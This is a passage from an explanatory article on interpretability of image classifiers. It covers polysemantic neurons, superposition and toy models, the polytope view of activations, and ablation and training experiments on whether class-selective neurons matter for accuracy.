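The rankings are also unstable, so a neuron near the top of one may be far from the top of another. When Gupta and Kumar used the top 40 patches instead of the top 50, the two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.42, although 40 of the 50 patches were the same. With the top 10 patches, the correlation was about 0.21. They also recomputed the nameability factor for 200 neurons with a different CLIP text encoder, the part that converts prompts into vectors, and the new values had a correlation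 of about 0.21 with the originals.

Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the clusters affect the neuron. For ten high-scoring neurons in layer4, they took an image, replaced the patch that activated the neuron most, and measured the change in activation. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's usual range. Patches from unrelated neurons lowered it, as expected, but so did patches from the neuron's own other cluster. If the neuron responds strongly to two features, exchanging one for the other should leave the activation high. The transplanted patch may not have fitted its new surroundings, but as it stands the experiment shows a preference for one cluster, not a strong response to both.

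The index is a continuous score, and the paper sets no threshold above which a neuron counts as polysemantic. The paper therefore does not report what share of neurons qualify, and given these problems, any share derived from the index would be hard to trust.

### What happens in larger networks?

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) examines how selectivity changes as networks grow. All of its models are transformers, including vision models with roughly 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The results therefore don't directly apply to convolutional networks like ResNet-50, but the method of judging neurons would work on them.

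Researchers ran pairs of independently trained models on the same images and looked for "Rosetta Neurons", pairs of neurons that are each other's closest match by the correlation of their activations. The number of Rosetta Neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, doubling the total gives about 52% more Rosetta Neurons, so their share falls by about a quarter.

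GPT-5.4, a general-purpose AI model, judged whether each neuron was monosemantic from its top 20 images and maps of where the neuron was active in them. It was told to count a common texture or shape as a single feature even when the objects differed, which should help with cases like the triangle neuron. In larger transformers, it judged more of the Rosetta Neurons, which are the most reproducible, to be monosemantic, and fewer of the others. Non-Rosetta neurons are the majority, and their share grows with model size, so these judgements suggest that larger transformers have more polysemantic neurons.

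Dravid and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4's reliability as a judge. After seeing a neuron's top 20 images, it had to pick out which of ten new images would activate the neuron, and was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The test was fairly easy, because the five wrong answers were images from the lower half of the neuron's activations. A more important problem for any count is that the share of neurons judged monosemantic fell as the number of images shown to the judge rose from 2 to 50, though the decline began to level off at around 20. The gap between the two groups of neurons stayed about the same throughout, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either percentage.

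### Why there is no single percentage

Any percentage of polysemantic neurons, even one from a better score, depends on which features count as "unrelated", and that term has no fixed meaning. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs. It is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" and polysemantic if cats and dogs are separate features. Mu and Andreas made this decision 128 times by eye. Researchers who use a clustering score make it when they choose a threshold and the model that computes the distances. No experiment on the neuron can show which level of detail is correct.

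Definitions of a polysemantic neuron also differ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls a neuron polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour for both. The counts above test only the first condition, because they are based on what activates a neuron. Even the patch experiment changed the image and measured the neuron's response, without checking how the network's behaviour changed. If a neuron responded to cars and another concept, but later layers cancelled out its car signal, it would count as polysemantic under the other measures but not under this definition. Counting neurons that meet this definition would require changing each neuron's activation separately for each of its features and recording the effect on the output.

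The 31% and the "few hundred" also both describe only the last convolutional stage of a ResNet, where neurons are closest to the class labels. Neither figure measures how common polysemantic neurons are in the middle layers of InceptionV1, where the cat and car neuron is. For ResNets, the evidence suggests that an analyst who picks a few dozen neurons from the last stage should expect to find several polysemantic ones.

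## Why do neurons mix unrelated features?

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons have to represent several. Researchers have demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data, but they don't yet know how much of the mixing in a real image classifier it explains. The most direct evidence from a real classifier is a circuit for cars in InceptionV1.

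### The car circuit

Olah and colleagues found a neuron in mixed4c that detects cars. Its weights show that windows in the upper part of its receptive field excite it, as do wheels in the lower part. The next layer could have a dedicated car detector too, since one large weight from the existing detector would be enough. Instead, the car signal goes to several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs.

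Some neurons respond to both dogs and cars even though the network already has a clean signal for cars by mixed4c. The mixing happens after that layer, through trained weights, which is evidence against the idea that the network mixes dogs and cars because it cannot yet tell them apart. The cat and car neuron, 4e:55, is two layers after the clean detector, so its mixture also comes after the network has separated out cars.

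Olah and colleagues conclude that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". They think spreading the car feature over existing neurons saves a neuron for something more important, and that a later layer can still recover the dog signal as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together. The circuit shows that the mixing is learned, but not that it is useful. Before training, random weights connect the car detector to every neuron in the next layer, and training may have kept some of those connections even though they don't help the network.

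### More directions than neurons

A layer with n neurons can fit only n directions at exact right angles to each other. If each feature has one of these directions, a weighted sum of the neurons can read that feature without picking up the others. But if the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. In 832 dimensions, the width of mixed4e, two random directions are typically almost at right angles, with a cosine of only about 0.03. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes superposition as a way of using this extra room.

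The price is interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of every feature whose direction overlaps with it. Some overlap is unavoidable. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, give a lower bound. Among d directions in m dimensions, at least one pair has a cosine of size

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

or more. For 8,320 features in 832 dimensions, this is about 0.033. One such overlap does little harm. But if thirty other features are active at full strength and their overlaps all have the same sign, the interference adds up to about 1, as much as the feature itself would contribute.

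Superposition works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. This is plausible for images, since most positions in a photograph contain no dog head or wheel. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of features a layer can use is still limited. Results from compressed sensing, a related field of mathematics, show that at a fixed level of sparsity, the number of recoverable features can grow only in proportion to the number of neurons, not exponentially.

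Shi and colleagues give a simple example of why interference does little harm when features are rare. Two features, f₁ and f₂, share a single number. Each is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores h = f₁ − f₂ and reads the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct unless the features occur together, in which case h is 0 and both readings are wrong. The expected squared error is 2p², whereas storing only the first feature and always reading the second as 0 gives an error of p. If each feature occurs 1% of the time, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. The ReLU is essential because a linear readout of h explains at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

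### An example with two neurons and three features

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents dogs by the direction (1, 0), cats by (0, 1) and cars by (0.707, 0.707). The first neuron responds to dogs and cars, and the second to cats and cars, so both are polysemantic. The linear readout of a feature is the value of its direction, a weighted sum of the two activations:

| What is present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dog readout | Cat readout | Car readout |
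|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Car | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Dog and cat, each at strength 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |

A dog alone produces a car reading of 0.71, and a car alone produces readings of 0.71 for both dog and cat. The last two rows are identical, so no readout of any kind can distinguish a car from a weak dog and a weak cat together.

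A neuron in the next layer can remove some of this interference. If it computes ReLU(neuron 1 − neuron 2), it outputs 1 for a dog, with or without a car next to it, and 0 for a cat or a car alone. It fails when a dog and a cat appear together, so this arrangement requires that dogs and cats rarely co-occur. Under the same condition, a sparse code can recover all three features.

A neuron that detects cars could instead use a threshold, subtracting 0.75 from the car readout and applying a ReLU. A dog at strength 1 gives a car readout of 0.71, so the neuron outputs 0. A car at strength 1 gives a readout of 1, so the neuron outputs 0.25. But a dog at strength 2 gives a readout of 1.41, and the neuron wrongly activates. The threshold works only while activations stay within a certain range.

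### What the toy models showed

In a real network, nobody knows the full list of features. Elhage and colleagues therefore made up their own and trained small networks to compress and reconstruct them. Each of the n inputs is one feature. It is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where h has only m numbers, fewer than the n features. Column i of W is the direction for feature i. Training minimizes the squared differences between x and x′, each multiplied by the importance assigned to that feature.

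With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When features were always present, the two most important each got a dimension and the network left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The transitions were abrupt. Without the final ReLU, networks kept only the m most important features at every level of sparsity. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same model with equally important features. It distinguishes a partial phase, in which some features overlap and the network leaves out others, from a full phase, in which it represents them all.

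These results concern directions and do not yet explain individual neurons. One could rotate h in any way, adjust W to match, and get the same outputs, so features have no reason to line up with single neurons. A ReLU on the hidden layer changes this, because it acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues added one and trained networks with ten features and five neurons, in which each feature was three quarters as important as the one before. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss:

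| How often each feature is present | What the five neurons represent |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | One feature each |
| 20% to 50% | Three have one feature each; two share three features |
| 15% | Two have one feature each; three share five |
| 12% | One has a single feature; four share six |
| 5% to 8% | All five are polysemantic and share eight features |
| 4% or less | Each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons |

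Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, enough for all ten features. The best of 1,000 networks may be tidier than a typical one, but the table shows that monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can exist in the same layer, as they do in InceptionV1.

In a third experiment, networks with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features, which required the hidden layer to do more than store its input. Again, neurons became more polysemantic as features became sparser, and those for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic the longest. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's top activations nearly all come from its main feature, and the others show up only at lower activations. This resembles the neuron in an AlexNet-like network whose top images were all dog faces, although it also responded to flowers.

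Elhage and colleagues also report that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth. In their toy models, sparser features lead to more mixing, which could explain the rise because deeper layers detect rarer features, such as floppy ears rather than edges. But Elhage and colleagues had no estimate of how sparse or important InceptionV1's features are, so the agreement is only qualitative. They say it is "very unclear" what to generalize from toy models to real networks.

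### Which features have to share?

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the problem as dividing up a limited budget. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity is 1 if it overlaps with no other feature, and decreases the more it overlaps. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than the layer's number of dimensions. In the example above, dogs and cats each have a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0 + 0.5) = 0.67, and cars have a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The total is 1.83 out of a possible 2.

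The best way to divide capacity among features depends on how much the loss would fall if each feature got slightly more. This benefit must be equal among features that share dimensions, because otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. Some features would benefit more than this even if they already had a full dimension, so each gets one to itself. Others would reduce the loss so little that they get no capacity.

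Scherlis and colleagues derived exact thresholds for a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. A feature gets its own dimension if its importance is above a value λ, which depends on how many dimensions are available. The network ignores the feature if its importance is below 2λ/(k − 1), and features between the two thresholds share dimensions. Here k is the feature's kurtosis, its average fourth power after it is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Kurtosis is high for features that are usually absent. For example, a feature that is nonzero 1% of the time, with a fixed size and a random sign, has a kurtosis of 100, so it shares dimensions if its importance is between about λ/50 and λ. If the same feature were nonzero half the time, its kurtosis would be 2 and it would never share, because sharing requires a kurtosis above 3.

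This explains how superposition distributes features, so it complements the hypothesis of Elhage and colleagues. It also suggests why some dog detectors respond to cars. ImageNet's classes include many dog breeds, so features that distinguish dogs probably matter more to the loss than car features do. But the thresholds come from a model with independent features and squared activations, so they are unlikely to hold numerically in InceptionV1.

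### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A layer can have polysemantic neurons even if it has at least as many neurons as features. For instance, Shi and colleagues describe two features at right angles whose directions are rotated by 45° relative to the neurons. If dogs are (0.707, 0.707) and cats are (−0.707, 0.707), each feature affects both neurons. But the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating the axes back gives one feature per neuron.

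Rotation is a less natural explanation for the layers of InceptionV1, where a ReLU prevents negative activations. In this example, a cat alone would need an activation of −0.707 in the first neuron. If features only raise activations, two directions at right angles cannot share any neurons. Rotation could mix features in such a layer only if some of them lower activations that something else has raised.

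Chance is another possible cause. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show with theory and experiments that features can end up on the same neuron even when there are plenty of neurons for all of them. Random initial weights may link two features most strongly to the same neuron, and training then strengthens both links. If each of 256 features starts on a random one of 1,024 neurons, about 32 pairs will share a neuron by chance. The overlap is most likely to last if the two features rarely occur together, because it then causes few errors for training to correct.

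*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports a similar result for a network with 16 neurons in its first layer, trained on a logical task with eight clauses. Each clause could have had its own neuron, but training produced overlapping codes and polysemantic neurons. The paper suggests that training is more likely to arrive at overlapping codes because they offer many more ways to solve the task than separate neurons do.

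For these reasons, finding polysemantic neurons does not prove superposition. Proving it would require recovering more features from a layer than the layer has neurons. The car circuit doesn't show this, and a chance overlap in the initial weights could also have produced it. Finding interpretable directions in a layer is not enough either, because dictionary learning can find them without superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

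Widening a layer should affect mixing differently depending on its cause. If the number of features stays the same, mixing that results from a shortage of neurons should disappear once there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Mixing by chance should decline only gradually, with the number of feature pairs that share a neuron falling by about half each time the number of neurons doubles. The test is harder in practice because a wider network may also learn more features.

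The cause also matters for attempts to train cleaner networks. In the toy models, penalizing hidden activations removed superposition but raised the loss. Lecomte et al., however, identify regularization, the general name for such penalties, as one cause of chance mixing. A penalty might therefore reduce one kind of polysemanticity and preserve another. This may partly explain why the activation penalty in the SemanticLens experiments helped some networks much more than others, although those experiments did not test for causes.

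### Are directions the right unit?

All of these explanations assume that a feature is a direction, and that a longer activation vector in the same direction means more of the same feature. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) question this assumption in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. They took InceptionV1's activations in a hidden layer for a photograph of a cougar and multiplied them all by a constant. This kept the vector's direction the same but changed its effect on later layers, and the network classified the image as a cheetah.

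The thresholds of later neurons explain how this can happen. Each neuron adds a constant that stays the same when the activations grow, which is why doubling the strength of a dog set off the car detector in the two-neuron example. A ReLU without this constant would not cause the effect, since doubling a positive input doubles the output.

Black and colleagues propose describing a layer by regions instead. Each activation vector turns every later ReLU neuron on or off, and vectors that produce the same pattern form a flat-sided region called a polytope. Within a polytope, the rest of the network multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, so a given direction has the same effect throughout. Neighbouring polytopes usually differ in the state of a single neuron, and the network transforms the vectors in them similarly. On this view, a feature is a group of nearby polytopes,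 and a polysemantic direction passes through several groups with different meanings.

They tested three predictions, mostly on a version of InceptionV1 that differs slightly from the original. Neuron 233 in its mixed5a layer responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

The first prediction was that small regions of activation space are monosemantic even where directions are not. Clustering activation vectors from one branch of mixed4c produced clusters that mostly had a single meaning, such as a particular type of animal. Directions that combine many neurons, learned from the data by matrix factorization, also appeared to be largely monosemantic. The experiment therefore supports the claim that regions are more monosemantic than single neurons, but not that they are more monosemantic than directions in general.

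They also expected more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They counted how many later neurons switched on or off between two activation vectors and divided by the distance between the vectors. This density was higher between classes. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew towards the output, and did not appear in an untrained network.

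The third prediction, that scaling an activation vector changes the predicted class where the vector crosses many polytope boundaries, was only partly right. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original vector and zero. When Black and colleagues scaled the vector up, the class often changed even though the vector crossed few boundaries. Polytopes thus seem to show how weak an activation can become before its meaning changes, but not how strong it can become.

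The evidence shows that the meaning of a direction in InceptionV1 depends on its strength, but not that directions are a poor description at the strengths ordinary photographs produce. Regions are also less practical because each one describes a whole combination, such as a dog next to a car, whereas directions represent it as the sum of two features that we can study separately. Black and colleagues acknowledge that polytopes do not yet provide features that we can understand independently, and they are unsure whether the gains outweigh the drawbacks.

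## Do class-selective neurons matter for accuracy?

Image classifiers can work about as well with much less class selectivity than they normally learn. Yet removing a single neuron from an ordinary trained network can make it much worse at recognizing particular classes. Both results came out of a dispute that began in 2018, when researchers at the AI company DeepMind argued that studying highly selective neurons may give a misleading picture of how networks work. If they are right, this would count against much of the research on single neurons.

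### The selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a measure from neuroscience. For each image, average the neuron's activation over all positions. Then average the results over all test images of each class. If μ_max is the highest of these class means and μ_rest is the mean over all the other classes, then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

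The index is 0 if the neuron's average response is the same for every class, and 1 if it responds to only one class. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, a neuron that averages 2.0 on cats and 0.1 on the other nine classes has an index of 1.9 / 2.1 = 0.90. A neuron that averages 1.1 on cats and 0.9 on the others has an index of 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.10. An index of 0.5 means the neuron's average response to its top class is three times its average response to the rest.

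A neuron can have a high selectivity index and still respond to many classes. Suppose a neuron in an ImageNet classifier has a mean activation of 1 on each of 20 classes of cats and cars, and 0 on the other 980. Its mean over all classes but the top one is 19 / 999 = 0.019, so its index is 0.96, although it is polysemantic.

The index also depends on the neuron's baseline. If we add 10 to every activation of the cat neuron above, its means become 12.0 and 10.1, and its index falls from 0.90 to 0.09. The neuron distinguishes cats just as well as before, because the next layer can subtract the constant.

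Morcos and colleagues point out that the index also misses neurons with a little information about every class. So they repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, and got similar results.

### Networks trained on true and shuffled labels

Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind first investigated why some networks generalize to new images while others only memorize the training images. They trained a fully connected network on the handwritten digits in MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For comparison, they also trained copies with some or all of the labels randomly shuffled. The more labels they shuffled, the more the network had to memorize.

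They then set neurons' outputs to zero, one after another in random order, and measured accuracy on the training images as they went. In the convolutional networks, they did this only in the last three layers. Accuracy started near 100% in every network, because even those trained on shuffled labels had memorized them, and eventually fell to chance. The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner than those trained on true labels.

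Networks trained only on true labels showed a similar pattern. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, the five that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. In another experiment with 96 combinations of training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Networks that generalize well therefore seem to depend less on any small set of neurons.

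Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activations to a standard mean and spread during training, made the CIFAR-10 networks more robust to ablation. It also lowered the neurons' class selectivity and raised their mutual information with the class, so more neurons carried information about several classes. Dropout, which silences random neurons during training, had a more limited effect. Networks trained with dropout withstood ablation up to the fraction of neurons silenced in training. Beyond that fraction, networks trained on shuffled labels again lost accuracy much faster.

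Morcos and colleagues silenced neurons one at a time and compared the increase in test loss with each neuron's selectivity. The rank correlation was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, so more selective neurons tended to matter less on CIFAR-10. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. In ResNet-50, removing selective neurons also did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

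Morcos and colleagues concluded that a neuron's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance and that highly selective neurons may even be harmful. They also warned that feature visualization and similar methods may be misleading. The evidence that selective neurons are harmful is much weaker than the evidence that selectivity predicts importance poorly. It comes partly from batch normalization, which lowers selectivity and improves networks but also changes many other things about training.

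### Damage to a single class

Overall accuracy is an average over hundreds of classes, so it can hide a large drop in one of them. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured the drop for each class separately. They trained both AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on the 365 scene classes of Places.

Neuron 115 in conv5 of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Since each of the 365 classes has the same number of validation images, these two classes contributed (23 + 15) / 365 = 0.10 points to the overall loss, about half of it. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in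 conv5, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Removing any neuron will lower accuracy on at least one of the 365 classes, because the network will always misclassify a few more images of some class by chance. The largest accuracy drop will therefore be above zero even for a neuron with no special role. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by removing random directions. They rotated the layer's activation space at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated it back. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a neuron did. Individual neurons in these networks therefore carry more class-specific information than random combinations of neurons do.

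They also searched for groups of neurons that each class depends on by removing the conv5 neuron whose removal did the most damage, then the next most damaging, and so on. Removing five neurons lowered accuracy on the class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The comparison favours the chosen neurons, since the search picks whichever do the most damage, but it shows that a few neurons can account for much of a network's ability to recognize a class.

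Zhou and colleagues agree that selectivity doesn't predict the loss in overall accuracy, but they call it a good predictor of the largest loss in any one class. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, replied that this relationship is significant but fairly weak. They put the correlation at about −0.22, where the minus sign means that more selective neurons cause larger losses. Squared, this means selectivity accounts for about 5% of the variation. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

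Selectivity is a better guide to which class a neuron affects most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this class from a neuron's selectivity for every class, using neurons from three copies of the AlexNet for Places. On neurons from two other copies, it was correct 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among the 365 classes.

The size of a neuron's weights is a better predictor of its importance than its selectivity is. In the AlexNet for Places, the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's weights was related to both the overall loss of accuracy and the largest loss in any one class. Morcos and colleagues found that this sum was unrelated to selectivity in their ImageNet network and negatively related to it in their CIFAR-10 networks. This fits their conclusion that some neurons matter more than others, but not because they are selective.

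How a network is trained also affects how much one neuron matters to a class, even when the architecture is the same. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalization reduced the class-specific damage from removing single neurons in AlexNet. Applying dropout to conv5 reduced this damage even more in conv5 but increased it in conv4, the layer before.

### Removing several neurons at once

Removing one neuron has little effect if another does the same job. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) showed this in a fully connected network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, which classified 94.6% of MNIST digits correctly. The researchers silenced the neurons of the first hidden layer one at a time, then in pairs. Silencing a pair often did more damage than silencing each neuron separately did in total. Silencing one pair made the network misclassify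 more than half of the sixes, although it had classified those images correctly after losing either neuron alone.

Their single ablations also show that a neuron can be important without being selective. Silencing neuron 19 mainly affected the digit 1 and lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points. Silencing neuron 12 had a large effect on several digits and lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, while silencing neuron 6 reduced it by only 1.4. Some ablations improved accuracy on a class. Without neuron 3, accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7 points, although overall accuracy fell by 25.4. The losses are much larger than in AlexNet, probably because the layer has only 20 neurons.

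Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, tested whether redundancy hides the importance of selective neurons. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and averaged their results over 35 to 50 copies of each. They ranked neurons by mutual information and by their own selectivity score, which measures how much a neuron's behavior on its most distinctive class differs from its behavior on images in general. Then they silenced more and more neurons, starting from the top or the bottom of each ranking.

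For the MNIST network, the result depended on whether neurons were ranked by informativeness across both hidden layers together or within each layer separately. When the layers were ranked together, silencing the least informative neurons first did more damage than silencing neurons at random, which made informative neurons seem less important. When each layer was ranked separately, silencing the most informative neurons generally did the most damage.

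Amjad and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences between the layers. Neurons in the second hidden layer carry more information about the class, but many are redundant. Neurons in the first hidden layer each carry less, but the second layer builds its features from them. A combined ranking therefore puts most of the first layer at the bottom, and silencing from the bottom removes the neurons that the rest of the network depends on. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

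Amjad and colleagues suggest that the same paradox reconciles their findings with those of Morcos and colleagues. It can explain only part of the difference, however, because separating the layers did not make the correlation positive in the CIFAR-10 networks that Morcos and colleagues studied. The correlation was negative in early layers and absent in later ones. The networks also differed. Amjad and colleagues used networks without convolutional layers, and the positive relationship was weak when they trained with batch normalization, which Morcos and colleagues normally used in their convolutional networks.

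Amjad and colleagues found considerable redundancy in their CIFAR-10 network. Its fourth hidden layer has 500 neurons, and they had to silence about 250 of the most informative ones before the network could no longer classify images at all. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. Silencing any one of the 250 would therefore probably have little effect, even if the network relies heavily on the group.

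Neurons with no class selectivity can still matter for accuracy. Amjad and colleagues describe two neurons that are each either on or off, where the class depends on whether exactly one of them is on. Each neuron is on equally often for both classes, so its selectivity is 0 and its activation alone doesn't help predict the class. The two activations together determine the class completely, but a measure that scores each neuron separately would rate both as useless.

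### Training networks with less selectivity

Ablation removes a neuron after training, when later layers have already adapted to it. Retraining can restore lost accuracy, as Meyes and colleagues showed in VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They silenced a quarter of the filters in either of the two layers where ablation did the most damage, then retrained the network with the earlier layers frozen. After one pass through the training images, top-5 accuracy (how often the true label is among the network's five best guesses) was within 1 point of its original value. Even after repeated rounds had silenced about 80% of a layer's filters, retraining brought accuracy back to within 4 points.

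A large drop after ablation thus shows that the trained network was using those filters, but not that it needs them to do the task. A small drop may mean only that other neurons do the same job. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argue that ablation therefore cannot show whether selectivity is beneficial or whether networks need to learn it. To test this, they changed the amount of selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

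loss = −Σ_c y_c · log(ŷ_c) − α · μ_SI

The sum is the standard cross-entropy, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network assigns to class c. μ_SI is the network's mean selectivity index, averaged over the neurons in each layer and then over the layers so that wide layers don't dominate. It excludes the output layer, which has to be selective. Because training minimizes the loss, a negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

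Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, and ResNet-20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 copies of each network for every value of α. The table shows the results of penalizing selectivity.

| Network and dataset | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 (no penalty) | 51.6% |
| | 0.22 (α = −1) | 53.6% |
| | 0.12 (α = −3) | Same as without the penalty, within error |
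| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 (no penalty) | Baseline |
| | About 0.09 | No change |
| | About 0.01 | About 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 (no penalty) | Baseline |
| | About 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
| | About 0.03 | About 1 point lower |

A neuron with a selectivity index of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to its preferred class as to the others. At 0.12, the ratio is only about 1.3, yet ResNet-18 was as accurate as before. Its accuracy was highest between these two values, with a gain of 2 points. The other two networks lost little accuracy but didn't improve, so reducing selectivity does not help in general.

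Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. Even the smallest positive α reduced accuracy, and at α = 5 ResNet-18 reached only about 25%. In ResNet-20, the reward also left many neurons permanently inactive, which could have explained the lower accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos ruled this out by using a leaky ReLU, which outputs a fraction of a negative input instead of zero. This eliminated the inactive neurons but did not restore accuracy.

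The penalty might only move class selectivity from single neurons to directions that combine several neurons. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by comparing networks trained with and without the penalty. They used a similarity measure that ignores rotations and found differences that a rotation could not explain. They also searched each layer for the most class-selective directions. On average across layers, even these directions became less selective as the penalty increased.

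A network could satisfy the penalty by adding a constant to its neurons' activations, as in the cat example above. In the search, however, Leavitt and Morcos subtracted each direction's lowest value before computing its index, which removes such a constant. Selectivity still fell on average, so a higher baseline is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The last two convolutional layers were an exception. The penalty made their neurons less selective, but their most selective directions remained highly class-selective, about as much as without the penalty. Penalizing only the last three layers also gave worse results than penalizing only the first three. It lowered accuracy in ResNet-20, and in ResNet-18 the best gain was less than half a point. The evidence that networks can do without class selectivity is therefore strongest for early layers. For layers near the output, the experiments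 mainly show that the selectivity doesn't have to be in single neurons.

Even in early layers, the result only concerns what networks can learn. A network trained without the penalty may rely on selective neurons even if another network could solve the same task without them. To explain why the AlexNet for Places recognizes bedrooms, we still need to know about its bed neuron.

### Selectivity in the first epochs of training

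If networks need so little class selectivity, why do they learn it? Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked the index in ResNet-50 over 90 epochs of ImageNet training. Selectivity rose sharply in all four stages of the network during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the first three stages and settled between about 0.2 and 0.4, but it stayed at about 0.7 in the last stage.

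They also silenced neurons at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the first three stages, this did less damage than silencing neurons at random at every epoch, though in the first and third stages it did more damage early in training than later. In the last stage, it did more damage than random silencing throughout training, so neurons close to the output seem to matter more if they are selective. Morcos and colleagues had found no such relationship in later layers, but they silenced neurons individually, which can hide the importance of a redundant group.

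Ranadive and colleagues then applied the penalty of Leavitt and Morcos to the first three stages, with α = −20. When they applied it from the start, the network was clearly less accurate and hadn't recovered after 60 epochs. When they waited until epoch 1 or later, accuracy was almost the same as without the penalty. They concluded that selectivity in the first epoch is essential to successful training.

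Another of their experiments suggests that "essential" is too strong. They applied the penalty for only the first four epochs, and the network caught up by about epoch 20. A network can therefore miss the early peak in selectivity and still reach normal accuracy. The lasting damage comes from a strong penalty that begins at the start of training and never stops. A weak penalty (α = −1) made little difference either way, and rewarding selectivity in the early epochs didn't help.

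The penalty may also have suppressed more than class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos calculated the index separately for each batch of training images. Ranadive and colleagues trained on batches of 256 images from 1,000 classes, so most classes in a batch would be represented by only one image. If they calculated the penalty the same way, a "class mean" was usually the response to a single image. The penalty would then discourage a neuron from responding much more strongly to one image than to the others, whatever feature caused the response.

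It is still unclear why selectivity peaks so early. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that the network behaves almost like a linear function at first, so all its layers learn crude class detectors together. In support, they found that the activations of early and late layers were much more similar in the first few epochs than later.

### Features smaller than a class

Two points about class selectivity are largely settled. A neuron's selectivity index poorly predicts its effect on overall accuracy, at least outside the last layers, and networks can classify images well with much less selectivity than they normally learn. Neither point shows whether networks need neurons that are selective for smaller features, such as curves, fur or wheels. Morcos and colleagues said in 2018 that they had not measured this.

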